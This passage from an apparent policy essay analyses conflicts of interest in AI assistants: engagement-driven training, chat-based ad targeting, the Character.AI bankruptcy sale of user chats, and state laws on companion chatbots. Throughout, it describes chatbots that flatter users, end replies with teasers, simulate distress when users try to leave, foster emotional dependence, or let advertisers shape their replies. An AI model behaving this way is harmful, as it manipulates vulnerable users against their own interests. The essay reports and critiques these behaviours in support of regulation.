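Lange is right that a model trained only on ratings could still become more engaging, because people rate flattery highly and say they would return for it. But by his own classification, this is disloyal only if the provider knowingly leaves it uncorrected to protect engagement. A provider that stopped considering retention in its decisions and kept correcting for flattery would have neutralized much of the conflict.

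Outside reviewers could measure any bias that remained. They might collect 1,000 pairs of replies that independent judges considered equally helpful, where one reply in each pair ended with a teaser. A reward model with no bias toward teasers would score that reply higher about half the time. If it did so in 650 pairs, the provider would still need to reduce the bias.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) offers partial evidence that providers can train for something better than engagement. The system learns from a weighted mix of longer-term outcomes, including signs of therapeutic progress and signs of a relationship, so that retention is not rewarded on its own. The researchers would have stopped their live experiment if distress or complaints had risen. However, retention can still influence replies as part of the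 mix, and the researchers acknowledge that the same method could serve a pure engagement goal. The method's safety depends on the weights, which a company under financial pressure could change.

### Removing the incentive

Removing the conflict would require income that does not rise with use. A user might pay $100 for a year with no automatic renewal, or a charity or health service might pay a fixed sum for a group of people. The provider would still want the user to buy another year or the funder to renew, so it would keep some incentive to encourage use, though a much weaker one.

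A fixed payment also gives the provider an incentive to discourage use, since making the assistant curt or slow to answer would save on computing. Doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient are similarly tempted to do too little. A rule that covered only excessive engagement would not address this problem.

The effect of removing advertising on the subscription price depends on who pays for free users now. In an invented example, a provider has 50,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month and 950,000 free users who each cost $1 a month to serve. Advertising to the free users covers that cost. Without it, the provider would need another $950,000 a month. It could raise the subscription to $39, assuming nobody canceled, or end free access. Many of the people who lost access would be those least able to pay a therapist.

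Removing ads from ChatGPT would still cost little per user. Before the holiday season, its advertising was earning about $2 billion a year, or less than $2 for each of its more than a billion weekly users, though many of them see no ads. That revenue doubled in about three months, so the cost of giving it up is rising quickly. Other incentives would be cheaper to remove. A company could stop paying staff bonuses for longer conversations, or stop charging more as a companion becomes more intimate, without ending free access to ordinary conversation.

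### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains that its section "No other objectives" commits the company to optimizing replies for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

This is close to a promise of loyalty, but it lets OpenAI judge which time spent is beneficial. The commitment is about replies, and OpenAI notes that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. The commitment is also about what OpenAI intends in training, and outsiders who test the model's replies would not learn why the company chose a particular reward.

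OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version organized around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that encouraged the woman to depend on it would fit badly with that value. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

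*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new text from the spec that criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but the decision remains the user's.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses engagement more directly. Under it, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's well-being is, and people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's reliance on rules. A general ideal may cover situations that the writers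 of rules did not foresee, but it gives auditors fewer specific requirements to check.

Neither document gives users a right to enforce it. Each company writes its own document, trains its models on it and can revise it. A false promise could still expose a company to a case like the SEC's against Schwab. A company that had promised nothing would be less exposed to such a case, which is a weakness of relying on voluntary commitments.

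### Adults who choose a companion

Strict rules could deny adults something they want. A widower may know exactly what a companion chatbot is and prefer an evening with it to an evening alone, and there is some evidence that such chats temporarily relieve loneliness. Adults are allowed to drink, gamble and join demanding churches, so it would be odd to forbid them an affectionate chatbot.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* acknowledges this objection but argues that a loyal assistant could still help people with risky choices, for example by answering questions about vaping while warning of the dangers. *Position* raises the related worry that assistants designed for long-term well-being may seem intrusive or moralizing. It proposes keeping the default for everyday work and addressing the risks where people's well-being is at stake.

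Much of the objection is to rules that containment does not require. The widower wants warmth, a good memory and perhaps romance, and a provider could offer all of these without using his return visits to train the model. He probably doesn't know the retention metric exists, so he has not chosen it. A daily time limit or a ban on romantic characters would restrict his own choices, and would need a justification other than the provider's conflict of interest.

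The objection is stronger against the last step in Lange's ranking. If a companion company could neither give up its income from users' attachment nor keep that income from influencing the chatbot, it would have to close the service, and its users might lose a companion overnight. Replika's users experienced something similar in 2023. Before considering closure, a regulator could order the company to stop training on engagement. If closure became unavoidable, the regulator could give users time to save their conversations and say goodbye.

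Some adults may want a companion that begs them to stay. Lange suggests that when a provider changes an assistant for users' own good, it should consider offering settings that let them choose. A clingy character could be one such setting, off by default and easy to turn off again. The company would still have to ignore the setting's effect on retention when deciding how, and how often, to offer it.

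## Advertising to users and reusing what they confide

A provider could drop every retention target and still have another interest that conflicts with its users'. It can sell access to them, or earn money from what they have told its assistant. This involves four separate acts:

1. The provider shows an advertisement beside a reply.
2. It lets an advertiser influence the reply itself.
3. It uses conversations to choose which advertisements a person sees.
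4. It transfers records of conversations to another company.

Suppose the separated woman asks where to invest her $60,000. The first act is showing an investment firm's ad under a neutral answer. The second is recommending the firm in the answer because it paid for the recommendation. The third is showing her the ad because she mentioned her settlement. The fourth is selling the firm her transcript. A company can do one without the others, and each calls for a different rule.

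### What the companies do now

ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its replies to adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot alter or rank ChatGPT's answers, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and the model cannot see the ads by default.

OpenAI also uses ChatGPT conversations to target ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. If the user leaves ad personalization on, the system can also draw on her past chats and memories. If she turns it off, any ads she sees on ChatGPT will still be based on her current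 conversation.

OpenAI promises never to sell user data to advertisers or share conversations with them. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, in temporary chats, or alongside sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and features.

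These are substantial protections, but the company can change them. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the ad rules had changed four times since March. In February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to show the most relevant ad first, but the current help page includes advertisers' bids among the ranking factors. The examples of sensitive topics also omit divorce and personal finance, and the woman's conversations move between grief and money within minutes.

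An auction gives the provider a financial interest in what people talk about as well as how long they talk. Suppose a divorce lawyer pays $30 per click and 2% of viewers click, while a meal-kit company pays $2 and 1% click. Showing the lawyer's ad earns 60 cents on average and the meal-kit ad earns 2 cents, so the provider makes 30 times as much when the woman discusses ending her marriage as when she asks about dinner.

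Separate systems would not remove that interest if the provider chose between versions of its model by comparing their ad revenue. Even if no advertiser influenced a reply, the provider could still choose a version that dwelt on divorce because it earned more. The commitment in OpenAI's Model Spec not to optimize replies for revenue addresses this risk more directly than its promise about advertisers does.

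OpenAI is also testing ads that users can talk to. *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which the company published in September 2026, introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. A label on the ad states that she is leaving the independent assistant, but she may have forgotten this ten messages later, because the sponsor's agent may be just as warm and attentive.

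Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its apps. In its example, a chat about hiking might lead to ads for hiking boots. Meta excluded conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health and several other sensitive subjects from ad targeting, but offered no complete opt-out. An ad below a ChatGPT reply at least appears next to the words that may have prompted it. On Instagram, the woman might see an ad for apartments days after telling Meta's assistant that she was moving out, with nothing to show her that the two were connected.

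Microsoft has shown ads in its consumer chatbot since 2023, and Google began testing them in the conversational mode of its search engine in 2025. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placements, though it may revisit the decision if it explains why. Anthropic's example shows that a large provider can operate without advertising, but it earns most of its money from businesses and developers, so giving up ads costs it less than it would cost a company with hundreds of millions of free users.

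### Whether people notice paid influence

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024) found that users have difficulty noticing ads woven into a chatbot's replies. The study's 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled targeted ads, or labeled targeted ads. They rated the replies with unlabeled ads higher, but once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

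The experiment had only about 60 people per group and tested a method that OpenAI says it does not use, so it is poor evidence against labeled ads below replies. But it suggests that neither complaints nor satisfaction scores would reveal an advertiser's influence, since people can't object to an ad they don't notice. A provider that trained on ratings might even end up rewarding replies with hidden ads.

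### What counselors may do with confidences

Counselors' rules on confidentiality mostly concern disclosure. The psychologists' code makes protecting confidential information a primary obligation. A psychologist may disclose it with the client's consent, or without consent where the law requires it or permits it for a valid purpose, such as protecting someone from harm. By that standard, a promise to keep conversations from advertisers addresses the main concern.

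But a professional can exploit a confidence without revealing it, as a therapist would by buying a house that a client had said she was about to sell cheaply. Catholic canon law forbids a confessor to use what he hears in confession to the penitent's detriment, even if there is no danger of revealing it. In-house ad targeting also uses what people confide without disclosing it. This doesn't necessarily harm the user, who may need a divorce lawyer and be glad to find one. A payday lender's ad would be harder to defend if it were shown because the user had mentioned running short of money.

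HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also generally requires therapists it covers to get a client's written authorization before using that client's health information to market another company's products for pay. The law covers insurers, health care providers who bill electronically, and their contractors, so it does not usually apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

Professions treat paid referrals differently. The counselors' code and Kentucky's rules for pastoral counselors ban them. Psychologists may divide fees with another professional only for the services each provides, not for the referral itself. Investment advisers may pay people to send them clients if those people disclose the payment and the resulting conflict of interest.

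| Act | Therapists | Investment advisers | ChatGPT's stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing an ad | No specific ban, but the rules on conflicts and exploitation apply | Allowed, subject to the best-interest duty | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| Paid influence on advice | Payment for referrals banned | Allowed with informed consent, if the advice is still in the client's best interest | No |
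| Targeting from confidences | Usually needs written authorization under HIPAA | Allowed within limits | Yes, from the current chat, and from past chats if personalization is on |
| Transferring records | Needs consent or a legal basis; a successor must protect them | Clients can opt out of many transfers to outside companies | No sale or sharing of conversations with advertisers |

The therapists' ban on paid recommendations suits chatbots better than the advisers' disclosure rule. An adviser's client can weigh one disclosed commission before moving her money, but a chatbot user might ask for 20 recommendations in a week. In Cain's experiments, disclosing a conflict left people worse off even when they had only a few decisions to make. A ban would also cost providers little income now, since they already say they don't sell influence over replies.

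### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already applied the main federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices to companies that used mental health information for advertising. One was BetterHelp, which sells online counseling with human therapists. Its questionnaire asked new customers about topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and the company assured them that their answers would stay between them and their counselor.

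The FTC alleged in March 2023 that BetterHelp had nonetheless given Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo customers' email addresses, IP addresses and some information from the questionnaire. BetterHelp used information about who had previously been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people and show them its ads. According to the complaint, this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. The company had left most decisions about its Facebook advertising to a junior analyst with no marketing experience and little training in protecting health information.

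BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. It described its practices as standard in the industry and said it had never shared clinical data from therapy sessions. But a company can betray a confidence without sharing clinical data, because an email address on a list of counseling customers reveals that its owner sought counseling.

The settlement banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and required it to ask the other companies to delete what they had received. BetterHelp also had to get people's express consent before other disclosures and limit how long it kept their data. It paid $7.8 million for refunds, less than $10 for each of the about 800,000 people the FTC found eligible.

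In April 2024, the FTC announced a case against Cerebral, which offered therapy and medication online and had promoted its service as "safe, secure, and discreet". Through tracking tools on its website and apps, Cerebral had sent companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok information on nearly 3.2 million people, including names, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. It had also mailed more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their treatment.

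Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, about $5.1 million of it in refunds over its cancellation practices. The rest was a $2 million civil penalty, which the FTC reduced from $10 million because the company could not pay more. The order also went further than BetterHelp's by banning Cerebral from *using* health information for most advertising, as well as from disclosing it.

Both cases relied heavily on broken promises, which limits their value as precedents for chatbots. A provider that discloses its targeting and keeps the data inside the company hasn't deceived its users or given their data away. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had acted unfairly by using and disclosing health information without express consent, a theory that doesn't depend on a promise. That theory might apply to a chatbot company that based ads on conversations about depression, but the cases settled without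 a court ruling on how far it extends.

### Utah's law and the People-First bill

Utah addressed chatbot advertising in a 2025 law, House Bill 452. The law covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist, if the company presents them as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe they could. The company may not sell or share a user's messages or identifiable health information, with limited exceptions, such as a transfer that a health care provider requests with the user's consent.

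The chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any business relationship behind it. The company may not use what a person has written to decide whether to show her an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The company may still advertise the chatbot itself, and the chatbot may recommend seeing a licensed professional. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

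Utah therefore permits labeled ads but bans using what users confide to target them, which conflicts with ad systems built on relevance. The law's main weakness is that it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant that has discussed the woman's grief for eight weeks, unless a reasonable person would think the assistant could provide therapy.

Three consumer groups have proposed extending these rules to all chatbots. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is model legislation for states. Its advertising ban closely follows Utah's wording but is not limited to mental health chatbots. A company could not use anyone's chat log to decide whether to show an ad, to choose the product or to customize the ad. It also could not sell chat logs, keep them for more than ten years, or train on an adult's messages without express consent.

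The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), Representative Valerie Foushee's federal version from July, keeps the same advertising and sale bans, cuts the retention limit to five years and adds a right to have chat logs deleted. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it, and users could sue. For a breach of the data provisions, a user could recover actual damages or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could multiply the award by up to five if the company acted knowingly.

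Those sums would solve the problem that BetterHelp's refunds illustrate, because users would not have to prove how much money a breach of confidence was worth. But the sums may be too large. If a company targeted ads at a million people and each won the maximum for one violation, the company would owe $10 billion.

A more practical flaw in the wording is that a ban on using chat logs "to determine whether to display an advertisement" could make a safeguard illegal. OpenAI has to examine a conversation to keep ads away from someone discussing depression. A provider could comply with the ban by showing untargeted ads everywhere, including under conversations about suicide. The drafters could avoid this result with an exception for withholding ads. The model bill already has a similar exception for testing for risks to users, which does not count as training.

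The federal bill would also forbid companies to claim that chats are confidential. That would prevent assurances like BetterHelp's, but it would also stop a provider with a truly confidential service from saying so. A better rule would let providers promise confidentiality and hold them to that promise.

The case against a targeting ban is that relevant ads help pay for free access and may be useful. Someone asking about divorce law might reasonably prefer an ad for a lawyer to one for a meal kit. Search engines have sold ads on this basis for decades, but people tell them much less than they tell an assistant, and search engines don't offer sympathy and follow-up questions. A narrower rule could allow targeting based on the topic of a single request while banning the use of memories, past chats and anything a person reveals when seeking emotional support. This rule would preserve much of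 the income, but the provider would have to classify conversations and would sometimes misclassify them.

### When the company is sold

Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, put its users' conversations up for sale along with the rest of its business. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, after a year of legal and regulatory trouble, including lawsuits over injuries to teenagers. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

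The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes private Character.AI chats about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some with characters that presented themselves as therapists. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one such character assuring testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

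American bankruptcy law gives such promises some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information, the company can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. Before approving the sale, the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). State attorneys general replied that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

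The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). An ombudsman advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first buyer to come forward for the app and the chats, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was an investment firm called Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

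The contract the two companies signed on November 16 required a court order letting the chats move without further consent. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI gave several assurances in the contract about privacy and age checks, all of which would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier template had left out all nine conditions the states wanted.

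Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to auction user chats. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The sale would also have included location-related data and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

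Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that Disney won a separate license to some of the technology for $20 million, and that the company says the license gives Disney no access to user data. The judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

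*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a concession that no accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, will go to the buyer. The sale still includes some conversations that users had as children, because a user who joined at 15 in early 2023 is now an adult, and one who lied about her age may be recorded as one. The attorneys general had objected to selling any chats that users wrote as minors.

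Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says the buyer intends to keep the platform running, and that the chats are moving so people can keep their characters and histories. This defense is reasonable, because deleting everything would take companions away from people who depend on them, as the Replika changes did in 2023.

Therapists' records also change hands when a practice closes or a colleague buys it. The psychologists' code requires members to plan for transferring records and keeping them confidential. HIPAA lets a practice pass records to a buyer without asking every patient, but the buyer must be covered by the law or become so. The duty of confidentiality therefore survives the sale, whereas the Character.AI contract let the seller's assurances lapse without replacing them.

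The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows that a court-supervised sale can preserve such duties. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and agreed to honor its privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data. Neil Richards, Hartzog's co-author on the duty of loyalty, was the ombudsman in that case.

A bankrupt company has particular trouble being loyal to its users because its managers owe creditors the best price they can get, and a buyer will pay more for data without restrictions. Congress or the states would have to set rules for such sales before a company goes bankrupt. The model People-First bill might do so, since its definition of selling has no exception for the sale of a whole business. Under a strict reading, a company could transfer a chat log only if the user directed the transfer or another narrow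 exception applied.

Requiring users' consent before transferring their chats to a buyer would be less disruptive than it sounds. People who still use Character.AI could agree the next time they opened the app and keep their characters. The company could delete the chats of people who never came back, since they wouldn't benefit from a buyer's promise of uninterrupted access.

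## Statutes on emotional dependence and false credentials

State legislatures have done more about emotional dependence than about advertising. Washington, Oregon and California have applied some of the counselors' rules against exploiting attachment to chatbots, though almost entirely to protect children. Other laws borrow from professional licensing and forbid chatbots to pose as therapists. These laws also protect adults, but they don't change a company's incentive to prolong conversations.

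### Washington's eight techniques

Washington's governor signed the state legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act defines a companion chatbot as one that can reply in an adaptive, humanlike way and sustain a relationship across several conversations. A company that knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The act lists eight such techniques, most of which resemble conduct that counselors' codes already restrict.

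| Technique banned with minors | Nearest counselor rule |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | Ending therapy that the client no longer needs |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | Not exploiting clients |
| Imitating a romantic partner | No romantic relationships with clients |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave | Not exploiting clients |
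| Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Suggesting other sources of help |
| Encouraging secrecy toward parents or other trusted adults | No close equivalent |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often | Ending therapy that the client no longer needs |
| Soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to the relationship | No undue influence when selling products to clients |

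Unlike the psychologists' standard 3.06, the act regulates the chatbot's behavior but not the company's interest in that behavior. A Washington provider may still choose between models by counting return visits, as long as it takes reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from using the listed techniques on minors.

The list may also miss some effective tactics. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest after the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to tell them. That teaser involves no distress or guilt, so it doesn't clearly match any of the eight techniques. The state could argue that the teaser discourages breaks, or that the general ban covers it because the eight are only examples. Three of the eight also apply only to behavior designed for a particular effect. Praise, for example, is a violation only if it is "designed" to foster attachment or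 prolong use, which may not cover flattery that a model learned in training.

The act protects adults much less. The company must tell them that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours afterward, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. The company must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. These duties extend well beyond companion apps. *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reported that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to add disclosures to their popular chatbots.

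Either the attorney general or an injured consumer can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that consumers get no fixed sum per violation, though courts may triple their actual damages. Consumers must also show an injury to their business or property. Suppose a 15-year-old spent $90 because her AI companion told her the relationship depended on it. She could recover up to $270. If she had instead stopped seeing her friends, she would probably have no private claim under this act, although isolation is one of the harms the legislature wanted to prevent.

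### Oregon's purpose test

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) takes effect on the same day as Washington's law and comes closer to a conflict-of-interest rule. If a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop its AI companion from delivering rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of" reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time the user spends with it. Because the violation depends on purpose, an internal retention target would be important evidence.

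But a purpose test could excuse a company whose training produced the same behavior by accident. The U.S. Supreme Court avoided that problem in the *Capital Gains* case by letting the SEC act without proof of intent. Oregon partly avoids it too, because a separate clause bans feigned distress and appeals to guilt or sympathy when a user tries to leave, regardless of the purpose. That clause probably still allows the "one more thing" teaser.

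Oregon's remedies are stronger than Washington's. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, even if the injury isn't financial. If an AI companion sent one teenager five guilt-inducing messages and a court counted each as a violation, the company would owe at least $5,000.

Oregon's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) contrasts this with the definitions in Washington and California, which may cover tutors and assistants whose main function is not companionship.

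### California's two laws

California's first companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to have a crisis protocol and to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexual content. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

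The law does not ban manipulative engagement. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards, but legislators dropped that clause. CalMatters (2025) reported that child-safety groups turned against the bill after the changes, while a technology trade association that had opposed it began to support it.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a much stricter law for children, Senate Bill 1119. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that allow children to take reasonable measures against a long list of behaviors. With a child, a chatbot should not:

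- encourage reliance on it for emotional support;
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- simulate romantic interest, or claim to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- use praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often.

The clause on flattery applies whether or not anyone designed the model to flatter, so it could cover a model that learned to do so in training. It will be hard to apply because the right amount of praise depends on the situation. A child who has just finished a first short story may deserve praise that would sound absurd for a spelling correction.

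Adam's Law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. These turn off memory and push notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Without memory, a chatbot can't detect that a child keeps returning with the same problem, but the law exempts information needed for the child's safety. It also allows memory for users aged 16 and over if the company adds effective safeguards.

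Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess its risks to children and mitigate them. Independent auditors then check the company's compliance. These requirements provide much of the outside review that Lange wants, but they cover psychological harms only if the harms are "severe and reasonably foreseeable", so a chatbot that made many teenagers slightly less interested in their friends might pass.

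*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties start on July 1. The law also deletes the older duties to known minors, apparently as of January 1. California may therefore have no requirement for break reminders for children in the first half of 2027.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires regular notices that the user is talking to an AI and referrals to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It protects adults as well as children but has no list of banned techniques. Nebraska's Conversational AI Safety Act, enacted in April 2026 and effective July 1, 2027, covers conversational AI more broadly. Orrick describes the act's safety and transparency duties as comprehensive and reports that Idaho has passed a similar law.

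### An Illinois bill that would protect adults

The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*, introduced as Senate Bill 3262, would give adults some of the protections that Oregon reserves for minors. It would forbid unpredictable rewards meant to maximize engagement time, simulated distress when a user wants to leave, and material misrepresentations about the product. Adults could have these features only if they specifically configured the product to include them.

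This opt-in would let adults choose a companion that pressures them to keep talking, while everyone else could end a conversation without that pressure. It would offer less protection to people already dependent on a companion, who may agree to the setting because the companion prompts them to.

The bill would also presume that any product is a companion if it remembers past conversations with a user and draws on them in later replies. Most assistants with memory would meet that test, so the duty would not depend on how providers marketed them. But the bill would also cover a coding assistant that remembers which programming language someone uses, unless its provider rebutted the presumption.

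Enforcement is the bill's weaker part. The attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $10,000 for an intentional one. Users could claim $5,000 per violation, but only over missing notices or crisis protocols. A user suing over a manipulative farewell would have to bring a product defect claim and prove a legally recognized injury. The bill would also bar companies from using Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post, as a defense, but a state cannot repeal a federal immunity.

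Legilist's *SB 3262* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee, with its last action on May 22, 2026. The bill will lapse unless legislators pass it before their two-year session ends in January 2027.

### Laws that reserve therapy for licensed people

Illinois applied its licensing rules for therapy to AI in August 2025. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including therapy delivered by AI. A therapist may use AI for scheduling and notes but may not let it counsel clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

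Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care and from claiming that a chatbot can provide it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids terms that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the care or advice, both in a product's advertising and in the chatbot's replies. It could therefore cover a companion app's "therapist" character, even one written by a user. The boards that license health professions enforce the law. Tennessee's Senate Bill 1580, in force since July 2026, prohibits AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional.

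California's legislature has also passed a bill that would forbid offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

For children, Adam's Law covers what a chatbot does as well as what it claims to be. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the chatbot was designed for that purpose and federal regulators oversee it as a medical device.

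### Why a title ban leaves the incentive alone

A chatbot that claims a false credential misleads people about its competence. Someone who believes it is a licensed therapist may follow its advice instead of seeing a doctor, so banning the claim is worthwhile. But the ban does not change what the company earns when users return to the chatbot.

A "wellness buddy" trained on retention can comply fully with a title law. In the earlier worked example, a provider gave weight to return visits and so preferred the style of reply that left something unresolved. Deleting the word "therapist" from its app would not change either style's score, so the provider would make the same choice.

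Human therapists take on duties when they are licensed. A psychologist who uses the title must also avoid exploiting clients and end treatment that no longer helps. A company takes on none of these duties if it gives up the title, and giving it up may even weaken a user's claim that the company owes her loyalty.

Illinois and Nevada restrict more than the use of professional titles, but their laws still depend on whether a company offers therapy, regardless of any conflict of interest. A careful nonprofit with no retention target would break Illinois law if it offered AI therapy without a licensed professional. A general-purpose assistant that never mentioned therapy could probably discuss depression with a user every night without breaking that law.

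### What an adult user would get

| Law | People protected | Main duty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Minors; notices and crisis protocol cover everyone | Prevent manipulative engagement techniques | Attorney general; injured consumers |
| Oregon SB 1546 (from January 2027) | Minors; notices and crisis protocol cover everyone | Prevent rewards meant to maximize time, and guilt at goodbyes | Injured users |
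| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | Everyone | Give notice if the chatbot could pass for human; keep a crisis protocol | Injured users |
| Adam's Law, California (most duties from July 2027) | Children, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Limit use and memory; prevent encouraged reliance and flattery | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| New York Article 47 (since November 2025) | Everyone | Give regular notice; refer to crisis services | Attorney general |
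| Illinois therapy act (since August 2025) | Everyone | Leave therapy to licensed professionals | State licensing department |
| Nevada AB 406 (since July 2025) | Everyone | Do not offer AI mental health care or claim to | State authorities |
| California AB 489 (since January 2026) | Everyone | Do not imply a health care license | Health licensing boards |

These laws would do very little for the separated woman who talks to a general-purpose assistant every night. In Washington, the assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot because it can sustain a relationship. From January, it would have to tell her at the start of each conversation that it is not human, which she already knows. If she mentioned suicide, it would have to refer her to a crisis service. The ban on eight techniques would not apply, because she is an adult.

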